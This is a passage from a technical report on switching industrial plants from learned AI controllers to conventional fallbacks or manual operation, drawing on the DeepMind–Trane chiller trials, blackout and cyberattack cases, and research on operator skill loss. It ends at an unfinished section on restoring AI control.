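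Matching the output alone doesn't determine all the internal values of a more complex controller. *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) uses one controller to get the most power from the wind and another to follow a power target. At each switch, it sets the incoming controller's internal values to those that would have reproduced the turbine's recent inputs and outputs as closely as possible. *Data-driven stabilization of an oscillating flow with LTI controllers* (2024) notes that bumpless methods usually need a precise model of the whole plant, and uses recorded data for one of its own switches. Operators who chose a learned controller because they had no good model may also have to use recorded data.

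If the learned controller only supplies setpoints, the PID loops below it keep running, so their integral terms stay correct. The jump at handover then comes from the setpoint, and moving the setpoint gradually from the learned value to the conventional one avoids most of the disturbance.

### When a smooth transfer is wrong

Bumpless transfer starts the fallback from the current output, which is usually reasonable after a dropout but may not be after a bad command. Suppose the learned controller has wrongly closed the steam valve to 10%, and a monitor removes the controller when the tank has cooled to 58 °C. A bumpless fallback starts at 10% and opens the valve gradually, and the tank cools below its lower limit of 55 °C in under three minutes. If the fallback starts from the usual 40% instead, the tank begins to warm at once.

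A plant therefore needs two rules for starting the fallback, one for when the controller is lost and one for when it is no longer trusted. In the second case, the fallback could start from a preset valve position or from the average position over an earlier, normal period. A sudden valve movement is then part of the correction, provided the equipment can withstand it.

The fallback also needs time to settle before the plant switches again. Suppose a handover can triple a deviation in the worst case, and the fallback then shrinks it with a time constant of 10 minutes. The fallback needs 10 · ln 3, or about 11 minutes, to bring the deviation back to its original size. If the plant switches again sooner, the disturbances can add up, even when each controller would be stable on its own.

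*Ensuring the Safety of Uncertified Linear State-Feedback Controllers via Switching* (2022) shows in a simulation how the length of time a fallback stays on affects stability. A controller had learned a destabilising rule from noisy data, and without a fallback the deviation grew exponentially. When the fallback stayed on for only one time step, the system kept oscillating around the switching threshold. When it stayed on for 30 steps, a single switch was enough to stabilise the system. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) calculates the minimum time a fallback must stay on in systems that change from a learned controller in one operating mode to a fallback in another.

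### A different operating point

Even a smooth handover can leave the fallback with a harder job than engineers designed it for. A learned controller often saves energy by running the plant closer to its limits, which leaves the fallback less time to act before the plant reaches one.

In the earlier example, colder water lowered the tank's resting temperature by 10 °C, and the tank took about 14 minutes to cool from 60 °C to its limit of 55 °C. If the learned controller had been holding the tank at 56 °C, it would have reached the limit in 20 · ln(10/9), or about 2 minutes. A five-minute watchdog delay would therefore be suitable at 60 °C but far too long at 56 °C.

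The process may also respond differently at the new operating point. At a low flow, the same movement of a steam valve heats the water more. Åström and Murray describe a process that becomes unstable when the proportional gain reaches 8. Suppose engineers set the fallback's gain to a safe 5, and the learned controller then moves the process to a point where the actuator has twice the effect. When the fallback takes over, the loop behaves as if the gain were 10, and it oscillates more and more widely. This fault could stay hidden for years, because the fallback never runs at that operating point until the learned controller fails there.

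Engineers can retune the fallback for the learned controller's operating range, or give it several sets of constants. They can also keep the learned controller within the range the existing fallback can handle, but this gives up some of the savings. Similarly, the wind-turbine method uses two controllers because each suits only one operating region.

### The Google, DeepMind and Trane trials

The best-documented handovers between a learned controller and conventional rules took place when Luo and colleagues tested their controller at a university and a commercial building. DeepMind and Google ran the trials with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. Each trial lasted three months, and the data for one of them cover July to November 2021.

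The plants chilled water to cool the buildings and released the heat through cooling towers outside. Every five minutes, the learned controller read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, including water temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers in use. Neural networks predicted the energy use and the effect on the plant's limits for up to 100,000 combinations of settings. The team retrained the networks daily on the latest data.

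The learned controller and Trane's conventional rules ran the plant on alternate days, so both had similar weather and a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. Luo and colleagues also compared the two only across hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. They excluded the first two hours after every handover so that one controller's effects did not count towards the other's results.

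The learned controller used 9% less energy than the conventional rules at one site and 13% less at the other. The team had tuned the conventional rules before the trials, so Luo and colleagues expect larger savings against an average plant. The learned controller kept within the plant's limits about as often as the conventional rules did. Its energy savings were largest in cool weather and at low load, when the equipment had spare capacity.

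The learned controller's settings were often quite different from the conventional ones. The conventional rules kept a fixed setpoint for the water coming back from the cooling towers. The learned controller usually set a lower one, so the towers used more power but the chillers used less. When the conventional rules took over, they had to move the plant back to using less power in the towers and more in the chillers.

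The learned controller had also learned to correct for a faulty sensor, and a fallback doesn't have corrections that exist only inside the learned model. The supply water had to be no warmer than 45 °F (7.2 °C), but the sensor inside one chiller read 2 °F higher than the main supply sensor. The learned controller set that chiller to 47 °F and got water at 45 °F. Setting it to 45 °F would have produced water at 43 °F, which is safe but wasteful. If the chiller's sensor had read 2 °F too low instead, the same 45 °F setpoint would have produced water at 47 °F, above the limit.

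Chillers can also delay the effect of a handover. To protect them, the team let them switch on and off at most once every two hours. The learned model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so hand-written rules decided how many chillers should run. If a fallback is under a similar limit and takes over just after a chiller has stopped, it may have to run the plant without that chiller for most of two hours.

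### Removal from control

In these trials the conventional rules were in charge by default. The learned controller could send settings at any time, but the plant accepted them only after an operator had flipped a switch. Luo and colleagues list the following reasons for ending learned control:

- The plant exceeded one of its limits by more than the tolerated amount.
- The learned controller produced no settings, because of a software bug or because its constraints ruled out every option.
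- Staff on either side were uncomfortable with its choices and turned it off.

The first two led to automatic removal. Trane's staff had to flip the switch again before learned control could resume after a manual removal.

Luo and colleagues do not report how often each of these happened, but they explain why the constraints sometimes conflicted. There were 59 on the controller's settings and 24 on the plant's measurements, and facility managers had never had to write such rules down. The team found the conflicts partly by comparing the two controllers, because the conventional one sometimes took actions that the learned one was not allowed to take. The learned controller could therefore have no permitted actions even when nothing was wrong with the plant, because its constraints were stricter than the fallback's.

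Some limits were so tight that the conventional rules broke them too. Switching to the fallback would then satisfy the removal rule without ending the violation. Engineers can check for this in advance by seeing whether the fallback's past operation broke the limits that will trigger the switch.

### What daily alternation shows

A plant that alternates daily between AI control and its conventional rules for three months hands over to the rules about 45 times. This is good evidence that the switch works, that the fallback still has the measurements it needs, and that it can run the plant for a day in current conditions. The alternation also shows how much an outage would lose, since a day on the fallback forgoes savings of roughly 9% or 13%.

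Daily handovers are weaker evidence about emergencies, because they are planned and the learned controller is usually working properly when it gives up control. After a real failure, the fallback may have to take over during a heatwave, with a sensor stuck on one reading, or after bad commands have pushed the plant to its limit. The trials also ran mostly outside the hottest and coldest parts of the year. Even if 45 handovers in a row succeeded, the failure rate under the same conditions could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

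The energy results also exclude the two hours after each handover, which are the hours that matter most here. Luo and colleagues removed them to keep the two controllers' results apart. That was right for a fair comparison, but it also removed any disturbance that the handover caused. The exclusion doesn't show that the plants needed two hours to settle. Operators who alternate controllers could learn a good deal by studying those hours separately.

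### How an unused fallback decays

Most plants would rather run the more efficient controller all year than alternate it with the fallback, and the fallback then gradually stops matching the plant. Luo and colleagues saw other changes at their sites besides sensor drift. Dirt and mineral deposits reduce a chiller's performance over months or years, and cleaning restores it immediately. During one trial, the team also made several changes to the software that passed commands to the equipment.

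CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine security agencies in seven countries, warns that changes to a production process can make an AI model less accurate. Such changes also affect a fallback, where they may be harder to notice. A learned controller that retrains every day can adapt to a worn chiller or a drifting sensor, so the plant keeps running well and nobody has a reason to repair the equipment or update the fallback's rules. The fallback then takes over with settings that no longer match the plant.

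Faults can also stay hidden in equipment that only the fallback uses. If such a fault occurs once every 10 years on average and stays hidden until the fallback runs, the probability that the fallback is broken after t years without use is 1 − e^(−t/10).

| Time since last use | Chance that the fallback is broken |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.03% |
| 1 month | 0.8% |
| 1 year | 10% |
| 4 years | 33% |

CISA asks operators to make sure every AI-enabled process can revert to traditional automation or manual operation. A fallback that worked when it was installed does not by itself meet that aim four years later.

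The strongest case against rarely used fallbacks comes from software, not plant control. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by the engineer Jacob Gabrielson, describes an outage at Amazon in about 2001. The website had begun to show delivery times for every product. The central database that held this data could not keep up with demand, so each web server ran a separate program that kept copies of the data. If that program failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months, until the programs on all the servers failed at about the same time. The servers then sent so many requests that the database locked up, which took down the whole website. Amazon's warehouses worldwide also stopped, because they needed the same database. Without the fallback, customers would have lost only the delivery times.

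Gabrielson concludes that making the main system more reliable is usually better than adding a fallback. This applies only partly to a plant, because a tank keeps filling and servers keep producing heat while the controller is down, whereas a website can show an error message and let the customer try again. Gabrielson accepts that some physical services need a contingency plan, such as whiteboards when an airport's displays fail. The argument is stronger for a process that can run safely for hours on the controller's last output, where a quick restart may be better than a complicated second controller.

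Where a fallback is essential, Gabrielson recommends using it as often as possible in normal service. Ideally, operators would run both systems all the time and regularly use the results of each. Alternating between them daily comes close but loses some efficiency. Running the fallback in the background without letting it act loses less, and it would reveal a crashed program or a missing measurement, but not a stuck valve or poor tuning, because the fallback's commands never reach the process.

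### Faults that disable both controllers

A common-cause failure takes out the learned controller and its fallback together. Even a small share of such faults can cancel most of the benefit of having a fallback. Suppose a plant loses its learned controller once a year, and the fallback is unavailable 1% of the time for unrelated reasons. If the two never share a fault, the plant loses both about once in 100 years. If 5% of the losses come from a fault that also disables the fallback, the rate is

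0.05 + 0.95 · 0.01 = 0.06 a year

or about once in 17 years. Making the fallback ten times more reliable would only extend this to about 20 years, since nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared faults. Separating the two controllers would help much more.

An AI controller and its fallback can fail together if they share equipment, most obviously sensors. If both read a tank's level from the same frozen transmitter, switching to the fallback doesn't correct the reading. A shared power supply or computer can also stop both at once. CISA notes that some industrial devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to function. If the fallback runs on such a device, a broken connection could disable it along with an AI controller in the cloud.

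Two identical copies of a program can fail for the same reason, as happened at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy on 14 August 2003, the day of a major blackout in North America. *How and Why the Blackout Began*, a chapter of the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's interim report, reports that the control room's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. The server running it failed at 14:41, and everything on it moved automatically to a backup server. The alarm program was still stalled after the move, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. This was conventional monitoring software, and its failure was only one of several causes of the blackout.

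The loss of both servers also interrupted automatic control of power stations, though the task force found no sign that this affected the blackout. Operators' screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh, instead of the usual one to three. Staff restarted the main server at 15:08, and its diagnostics showed every process running, but the alarms were still frozen. For more than an hour, nobody in the control room understood that the computers were not working properly.

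The transfer to the backup failed because it copied the stalled program's state, including the fault. Copying state is meant to prevent a jump in the control output when a healthy program hands over. If the fault is in the stored state, a backup that starts fresh avoids it. If the same input would stall any copy of the program, the backup needs different software, like the older control laws on the Boeing 777.

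A network can disable separate devices even when their software has nothing in common. NRC (2007), a notice from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes such a case at Unit 3 of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant on 19 August 2006. The reactor's two recirculation pumps, which push water through its core, had separate controllers on the same plant network. Excessive traffic on that network made both controllers unresponsive, and the pumps stopped. A controller in the water treatment system failed at the same moment, even though it had a second unit meant to take over from the first.

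On a basic network of this kind, every device has to read every broadcast message, including those meant for other devices. Too many messages can make a device respond late or lock up. Tests at the plant confirmed that the existing network could carry enough traffic to disable the pump controllers. The plant's owner could not determine whether the water treatment controller had caused the traffic or had also been disrupted by it. Before restarting the reactor, staff disconnected the pump controllers from the network, and the owner later added firewalls to limit the traffic reaching such devices.

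The pump controllers were conventional, but a learned controller would also add traffic to a network like this one, and a faulty one could flood it. The fallback would then have to work without the network. At Browns Ferry, the safety systems were separate from the failed controls. In a July letter, NRC (2007) wrote that the safety systems had all performed as designed and that the operator had followed established procedures to shut the reactor down safely by hand.

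## Whether operators can take over by hand

When the automatic fallback fails, or the plant never had one, operators have to run the process themselves. At Yokkaichi the learned controller replaced a manual task, so the operators' skill with the two valves is part of the plant's fallback. Nearly all the evidence on such takeovers comes from conventional automation, aircraft and simulators. It suggests that people keep well-learned hand skills fairly well with little practice, but lose more of their ability to work out what a system is doing and what to do next.

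### What operators can lack

A takeover can go wrong because the operators lack any of four things:

- Practised skill is the ability to move a valve by the right amount at the right time.
- Awareness of the plant's present state includes which way the levels and temperatures are heading, what the controller has just done and which equipment is out of service.
- Understanding of how the process works lets an operator find a response when no written procedure fits.
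- Enough people means trained staff in sufficient numbers, both in the control room and at the equipment.

To take over by hand, operators need the skill to run the system, knowledge of its current state and a way to operate the equipment. Each need has a different remedy. Simulator sessions can restore skill, but operators also need a good display to see current tank levels and a separate way to open a valve at a pumping station 20 km away.

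An operator at Yokkaichi who adjusted the valves every 15 minutes did so about 32 times in an eight-hour shift. Each adjustment gave the operator practice and a reason to look at the tower. When the AI adjusts the valves instead, operators lose that practice and need another reason to check the tower.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem and deals mainly with process plants. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to operators, who also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. When it does fail, something is probably wrong with the process too, so the operator has to take unusual actions. This requires more skill than average and less pressure, but the operator is out of practice and has more to do than usual.

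When operators stop controlling a plant by hand, they first lose precision in the size and timing of their actions. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced process operators moved a plant to a new setting with very few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing above and below the target. An experienced operator who has only watched the automation for a long time may now perform like an inexperienced one.

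Suppose the steam-heated tank from the earlier sections has cooled to 55 °C, and the valve has to end up 5% further open to hold it at 60 °C. A practised operator knows roughly how far to open it. An operator who is out of practice opens it by 2%, waits five minutes, sees little change and repeats. After 25 minutes the tank reaches 60 °C, but by then the valve is 10% further open, enough to heat the tank to 65 °C. The operator has to start closing it, and may well close it too far. The swinging temperature also makes it hard to tell whether the equipment is faulty or the last correction was too large.

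Knowledge of a process is also easier to recall when people use it often. They build it by acting on the process and seeing the result, and classroom teaching alone doesn't replace that practice. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. Yokkaichi may face the same problem. Its veterans moved the valves by hand for years, but an operator who joined after April 2022 may have learned the job with the AI already moving them.

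Operators need time to learn what a process is doing. In manual plants, they sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who suddenly has to take over gets no such preparation and has to make decisions with very little information.

In the water tank example from the earlier sections, operators had 67 minutes if the pump held its last speed and 6 if it stopped. An operator who needs 20 minutes to understand the situation could save the tank only in the first case. Bainbridge similarly argues that manual takeover suits processes that can be left alone for several minutes. She says failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that the plant should not be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences would be unacceptable. For failures between these extremes, operators can gain time with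 responses they have practised enough to perform without thinking.

Even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators write a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but someone has to notice if they stop working, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003.

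Operators face a more basic difficulty when the controller makes better decisions than they do. They can't check each decision, only judge whether it looks acceptable. The operators at Yokkaichi who phoned to ask about stopping the AI faced this problem, because a good but unfamiliar move can look like a bad one from the control room.

Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine. When the compensation ended, the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. A learned controller that compensates for a worn pump could surprise operators just as badly. Bainbridge argues that the automatic system should also watch for unusual movements of its own controls,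 and should fail obviously.

To keep up manual skills, Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or using a simulator if that isn't possible. A crude simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn to react quickly and accurately. At one automated plant, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual.

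Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" argues that the most reliable automation may need the largest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice at manual control. The argument is persuasive, but Bainbridge didn't test it experimentally. Later researchers have tested parts of it, with mixed results.

### Takeovers in the laboratory

Kaber and Endsley had 30 university students play a computer game in which coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen. Students scored points for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that got through. The study compared ten ways of dividing the work, from fully manual to fully automatic, which varied in whether the person or the computer monitored the screen, worked out options, chose one and carried it out. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation handed full control to the student three times,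 for a minute each time. In the other two, the researchers froze the game and asked the student about its current state.

The students dealt with the most boxes when the computer helped carry out actions but left the planning to them. They dealt with fewer when they shared the planning with the computer. Kaber and Endsley conclude that engineers should divide a job so that people stay involved, instead of automating everything they can and leaving people the rest. The trials were far too short for anyone to lose a skill, so this kind of experiment is mainly about awareness and workload.

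Endsley had earlier studied a navigation task in which people used an expert system, a program that applies rules to give advice. After the system failed, people made decisions slowly, and this slowness was associated with poor awareness of the situation. Keeping people more involved in control reduced the loss of awareness.

The broadest summary of these experiments is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 of them. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues found in it that more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), they call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

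The meta-analysis ranked the systems in each experiment by how automated they were and compared those ranks with people's performance. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that performance improved with every step up in automation, and −1 that it got worse with every step. The correlation averaged 0.51 in routine operation (16 studies) and −0.34 when people had to go back to doing the task by hand (nine studies). More automation therefore tends to make takeovers worse, though several of the nine studies found no such effect.

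The trade-off was much steeper in studies that compared a system that only analysed information with one that also chose the action, where the correlation with takeover performance was −0.90. That figure comes from six experiments at most, so its exact size means little, but the direction makes sense because people who choose actions themselves have to keep track of the situation. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, which compared three aids for a supervisory control task, likewise found takeover problems with the most automated one.

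In January 2022, the AI at Yokkaichi went from recommending valve positions to setting them. Based on the laboratory results, operators should have been better prepared to take over by hand when the AI was only advising them.

Most participants in these 18 experiments were students with at most hours of experience at their task. Control-room operators have years of experience, work in crews and can rely on procedures and alarms.

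### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect by having licensed crews carry out realistic procedures with different amounts of automation in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. As automation increased, the crews' awareness of the situation improved, and they handled failures no worse. The paper concludes that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex workplaces.

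Wickens and colleagues object that the automation in this experiment never failed. The support system guided crews through tests of a pressure relief system, and it kept working when a valve in the relief system didn't close. A crew with better support could deal with a stuck valve at least as well as before and still be no better prepared to lose the support.

They also object that the awareness test asked which measurements were important, which a trained operator could answer from general knowledge without knowing whether a particular valve was open at that moment, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to detect a difference. The crews' own ratings did show more trouble with being out of the loop as automation increased.

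The experiment gives some assurance that automation doesn't worsen a crew's response to ordinary plant faults while it is running. Because of the first objection, though, it is no evidence about what happens when the automation stops and an operator has to take over.

An earlier study from the same research programme comes closer to a takeover. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed four simulator studies. In one of them, from 2009, automation brought a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators stepped in when systems failed. They weren't used to automation that controlled the whole plant, so they should have been prone to losing track of it. Experts identified 17 probable cases of this. After further review, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred.

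That study was exploratory, and it also varied several other things, including staffing and displays. Still, it suggests that the laboratory results are too pessimistic for trained crews. Wickens and colleagues say the question is open for real workplaces. A plant manager can't settle it from the literature and would learn more by watching the plant's own operators take over.

### Hand skills and thinking skills in the cockpit

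Airline pilots are a useful comparison because, like the Yokkaichi veterans, they once did by hand what the automation now does. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. They flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a flight director (a display that shows the pilot which way to steer), and then by hand without it.

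All 16 pilots had trained thoroughly in flying by instruments alone, but only two still practised it even sometimes. They were still mostly good at it. During the arrival phase, they strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude in 10% of cases when flying by hand, with or without the flight director, compared with 2% on autopilot. Neither the amount of automation nor recent practice had a statistically significant effect in that phase.

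Pilots unexpectedly did worse at holding their assigned speed with the flight director on during the missed approach, a busy phase in which the pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away. They missed the speed in 12 of 32 cases with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but in only 2 of 32 without the flight director. The researchers also saw elevated errors in the arrival phase, and suggest that the automatic throttle, or the pilots' understanding of it, may cause trouble when the autopilot is off. Plants could have the same problem. An operator who takes over one valve while other loops stay automatic has to know how those loops will react, which may be harder than running the whole unit by hand.

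The pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with tasks that depended on thinking than with hand flying. In one test, the researchers switched off the cockpit's failure warnings without telling the pilots and introduced instrument faults, which the pilots had to recognise for themselves. In another, the pilots navigated without the computer that tracks the aircraft's position and changes course at each waypoint. None of the 16 practised this any more. All but one could still tune the radio beacon and set a course towards it, but the pilots missed their assigned altitude in 5 of 32 cases, by an average of 4,686 feet.

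The pilots' attention may be part of the explanation. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20.0% of the time on autopilot, 11.7% when flying by hand with the flight director, and 6.9% when flying by hand without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was on tended to do worse on the thinking tasks without it. This is a correlation among 16 people, so it doesn't prove that mind-wandering causes skills to fade. Casner and colleagues think that thinking skills may last if pilots keep actively supervising the automation.

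An older experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which Casner and colleagues describe, had a similar result. After four months without flying, pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skills if they had learned them well, but their thinking skills, including memory for procedures, had deteriorated significantly.

Practice may matter more than Casner's small sample suggests. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), 57 Airbus pilots flew a 45-minute approach and landing by hand, and their level of practice and training made a significant difference. The pilots came from groups at opposite ends of the range of practice and training, so some of the difference may come from how well they had originally learned the skill.

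Veterans at Yokkaichi probably have skills that are just as deeply learned, since one adjustment every 15 minutes adds up to about 35,000 a year, shared among the shifts. But their task is more like navigation than steering. Process operators have to remember how the tower responds, anticipate the effect of a change in the weather and decide which valve to move first, and they rarely need quick hands. The reassuring result about hand flying therefore applies less well to plant control than the worrying one about navigation.

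### Doctors who had got used to AI

The best-known evidence on skill loss from machine-learning software comes from medicine, and concerns perception rather than control. In 2025, researchers at four endoscopy centres in Poland reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on the introduction of AI that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months after it was introduced with examinations from the three months before.

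The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 examinations. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points.

But nobody assigned the patients or the timing at random, so the patients in the second period may have differed from those in the first, or the doctors may have been busier. The result doesn't prove that the AI caused the drop, but it is a reason to take skill loss from AI seriously and to expect that it can appear within months.

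If the effect is real, plant operators could lose even more skill than these doctors did. The doctors still carried out every examination themselves, with AI help in only one part of it, and they regularly worked without the AI, whereas the operators at Yokkaichi gave up the whole task. On the other hand, a doctor looks for something that may be barely visible in a moving picture, while a plant operator reads numbers and trends that remain on the screen. Skill in reading trends might last longer, though nobody has shown this for operators who lost a learned controller.

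### Restoring skill with practice

*Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) starts from a theory that learned skills stay in memory, but people lose access to them when they don't use them. If that is right, a short refresher should restore much of an operator's faded skill without full retraining.

They tested this with a simulated wastewater plant, in three studies of 80 engineering students each. The students learned to start the plant up, a job that operators seldom do and can easily forget. In the first study, they had three minutes to complete 13 steps in a fixed order. In the second, the later steps depended on temperatures in the plant. In the third, the students had to run a second sequence alongside the first, triggered by the level in a tank. They also had to keep checking another tank's level, as a real operator would.

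In the first week, the students trained for two hours. A week later, three-quarters of them had a refresher of about 30 minutes. One group practised the start-up again, one took a test on it, and one rehearsed it mentally or on paper. The remaining quarter had no refresher. In the third week, all of them started the plant without help.

Refreshers reduced mistakes in all three types of task, and practice helped most, although research on learning from texts had suggested that a test might work better than more practice. Plant operators should therefore run the process or a simulation of it, as rereading the procedure is a weaker substitute.

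The experiment is good evidence that a short refresher works for beginners after a short break. But the students had never been experts, and their break lasted two weeks rather than several years of AI control. Veterans who once ran the tower thousands of times might need less practice to regain their skill, but newer operators might never have developed much of it.

*What should I do now?* reports two studies of refresher training in the chemical industry. In the first, 24 trainee chemical technicians made fewer errors and responded faster after refreshing their emergency skills in virtual reality. In the second, 45 people took a game-based teamwork refresher over three sessions during their normal work, and afterwards used more of the skills it taught. The samples are small, and a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the effect of the training from the effect of repeating the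 test. But the refreshers were short enough to fit into a working plant's schedule.

Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023), a trade podcast with the human-factors engineer Dave Strobhar, discusses research which found that the model-based supervisory layer described in the first section can weaken operators' skills. Learned controllers that choose setpoints do much the same job in a plant, so there is little reason to expect them to weaken those skills less. A podcast is weak support for a specific figure, but this one suggests that the problem is not confined to cockpits and student laboratories.

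### AI advice in a simulated control room

Most research on control-room operators and modern AI is about AI that advises the operators. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which two groups, totaling 47 chemical engineering graduate students, ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Both groups had alarms and on-screen procedures. One group also had an AI that named the likely cause of a developing fault and recommended what to do, including exact control settings worked out by reinforcement learning.

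The participants dealt with faults in scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In one, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and they had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In another, only a field operator at the equipment could fix a cooling fault, and the participant in the control room had to keep the reactor from overheating in the meantime. This is an example of the fourth deficit, because even a skilled control room operator would have needed the colleague outside.

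The AI reduced the participants' perceived workload and improved their performance. According to the paper's abstract, it also increased their awareness, but according to the introduction, awareness may fall and users may rely on the system too much. Both could be true, because an AI that points to the cause of a fault can help users understand that fault better while giving them less reason to look at the rest of the plant.

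The experiment compared people who had the AI with people who didn't. To learn how operators cope with an outage, researchers would have to let them get used to an AI for months and then take it away. The study of Polish doctors comes closest to that design, but this report has no comparable result for a control room where an AI operates the valves.

### Ukraine's power grid, 2015

Most real cases of sudden manual operation come from cyberattacks. The cases below all involved conventional control systems or ordinary computers rather than learned controllers, but they show what manual operation requires outside an exercise.

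On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations. Around 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers also damaged the communication equipment that carried commands to the substations, so operators couldn't reclose the breakers from their screens. Staff went to the substations, closed the breakers by hand, and restored power within about six hours.

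Restoring the computers took much longer than restoring the supply. More than two months later, staff still had to work some breakers by hand. The distributors had kept equipment that people could operate on site and staff who could operate it, so the main constraint was getting staff to the substations. A delay in getting there prolongs the outage, but closing the breaker an hour later still restores power. A chemical process that is drifting towards a limit can't be left that long.

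### Norsk Hydro, 2019

On 19 March 2019, ransomware encrypted files on computers across Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees. The company disconnected its plants from the network and switched to manual operation where it could.

The smelters kept running, with more manual work than usual, but the division that presses aluminium into window frames, car parts and other profiles fell to about half its normal output in the first days. A week after the attack it was back to 70–80%, except for its building-systems unit, which was still almost at a standstill. The company put the cost of the first full week at 300 to 350 million kroner.

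At some plants, retired workers also came back to help run the lines the old way. This illustrates Bainbridge's concern about later generations of operators. The company could still call on people who had learned the work before computers did so much of it, but some of them had already retired, and fewer are available every year.

The Norsk Hydro case is weaker evidence about controlling a process by hand than it may seem, because much of the damage was to office systems. Manual operation there often meant working from paper orders and paper production settings. A plant that loses a learned controller would normally keep its order system and operator screens, but it could share one weakness with Norsk Hydro. If the settings for running a unit by hand are stored only on the failed server, even a skilled operator may not know where to begin. Keeping printed copies of those settings would be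 a cheap remedy.

### US water utilities, 2026

In July 2026, hackers attacked water systems in several US states. Some utilities took their systems offline, switched to manual mode and told residents to boil their water (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). Almost a month later, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) described the disruption as limited. The hackers had affected water pressure in some towns, where the boil-water notices were a precaution. US officials warned that the attackers were using an AI-written script against a type of device common in water systems.

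The cases show that small utilities can supply water without their automatic controls, at least for a while, but not how well they do it. The hackers disturbed the pressure, so a boil-water notice may be due to the attack rather than a mistake by staff working by hand. Sabin doesn't give the length of manual operation or the number of extra staff, the two figures another utility would most need for planning.

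A British power plant attacked at around the same time shut down for four days instead, with no effect on the country's wider electricity supply, according to a Telegraph report that Sabin cites. Other power stations could make up for the loss. But a town usually has only one water system, so its operators have to keep it going by hand, even if they do it badly.

These attacks were harder on operators in one respect than losing a learned controller usually is, because after an intrusion staff can't be sure the screens are accurate and may have to read gauges at the equipment. If a learned controller merely crashes, the measurements, alarms and local loops normally keep working, and one or two people may be enough to take over by hand.

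### How many people it takes

The number of operators needed to run units by hand depends on how many units lose their controller at once. Suppose one unit takes 3 minutes of an operator's attention in every 15. That is a fifth of the operator's time, which is manageable on an ordinary shift. Five such units take all of it, leaving no time for alarms or phone calls. If a server shared by the learned controllers of ten units fails, the plant immediately needs two people who do nothing else, and realistically three.

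| Units on manual | Attention needed | Operators fully occupied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 minutes in every 15 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 15 minutes in every 15 | 1 |
| 10 | 30 minutes in every 15 | 2 |

On a night shift, the extra staff may be at home. If they need an hour to arrive, any unit that would reach its limit sooner has to be run by the staff already there, slowed down or stopped. The operators on duty can't give all ten units equal attention, so someone has to decide in advance which ones to run by hand and which to shut down first.

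During a long outage, keeping two extra operators on duty around the clock takes six people a day on eight-hour shifts, and more to cover days off. A plant that reduced its staff because the AI had taken over the work may have enough people to run by hand for the first night but not into a second week.

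## Bringing the AI controller back, at one site and at many

When a learned controller comes back online, the plant has to hand over control a second time. The controller has missed whatever happened during the outage, and some of its old commands may still be on their way to the equipment. If one fault took out controllers at many sites, they may all come back at once. Most of the evidence again comes from conventional automation, mainly Australian rooftop solar and Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025.

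### What changes during an outage

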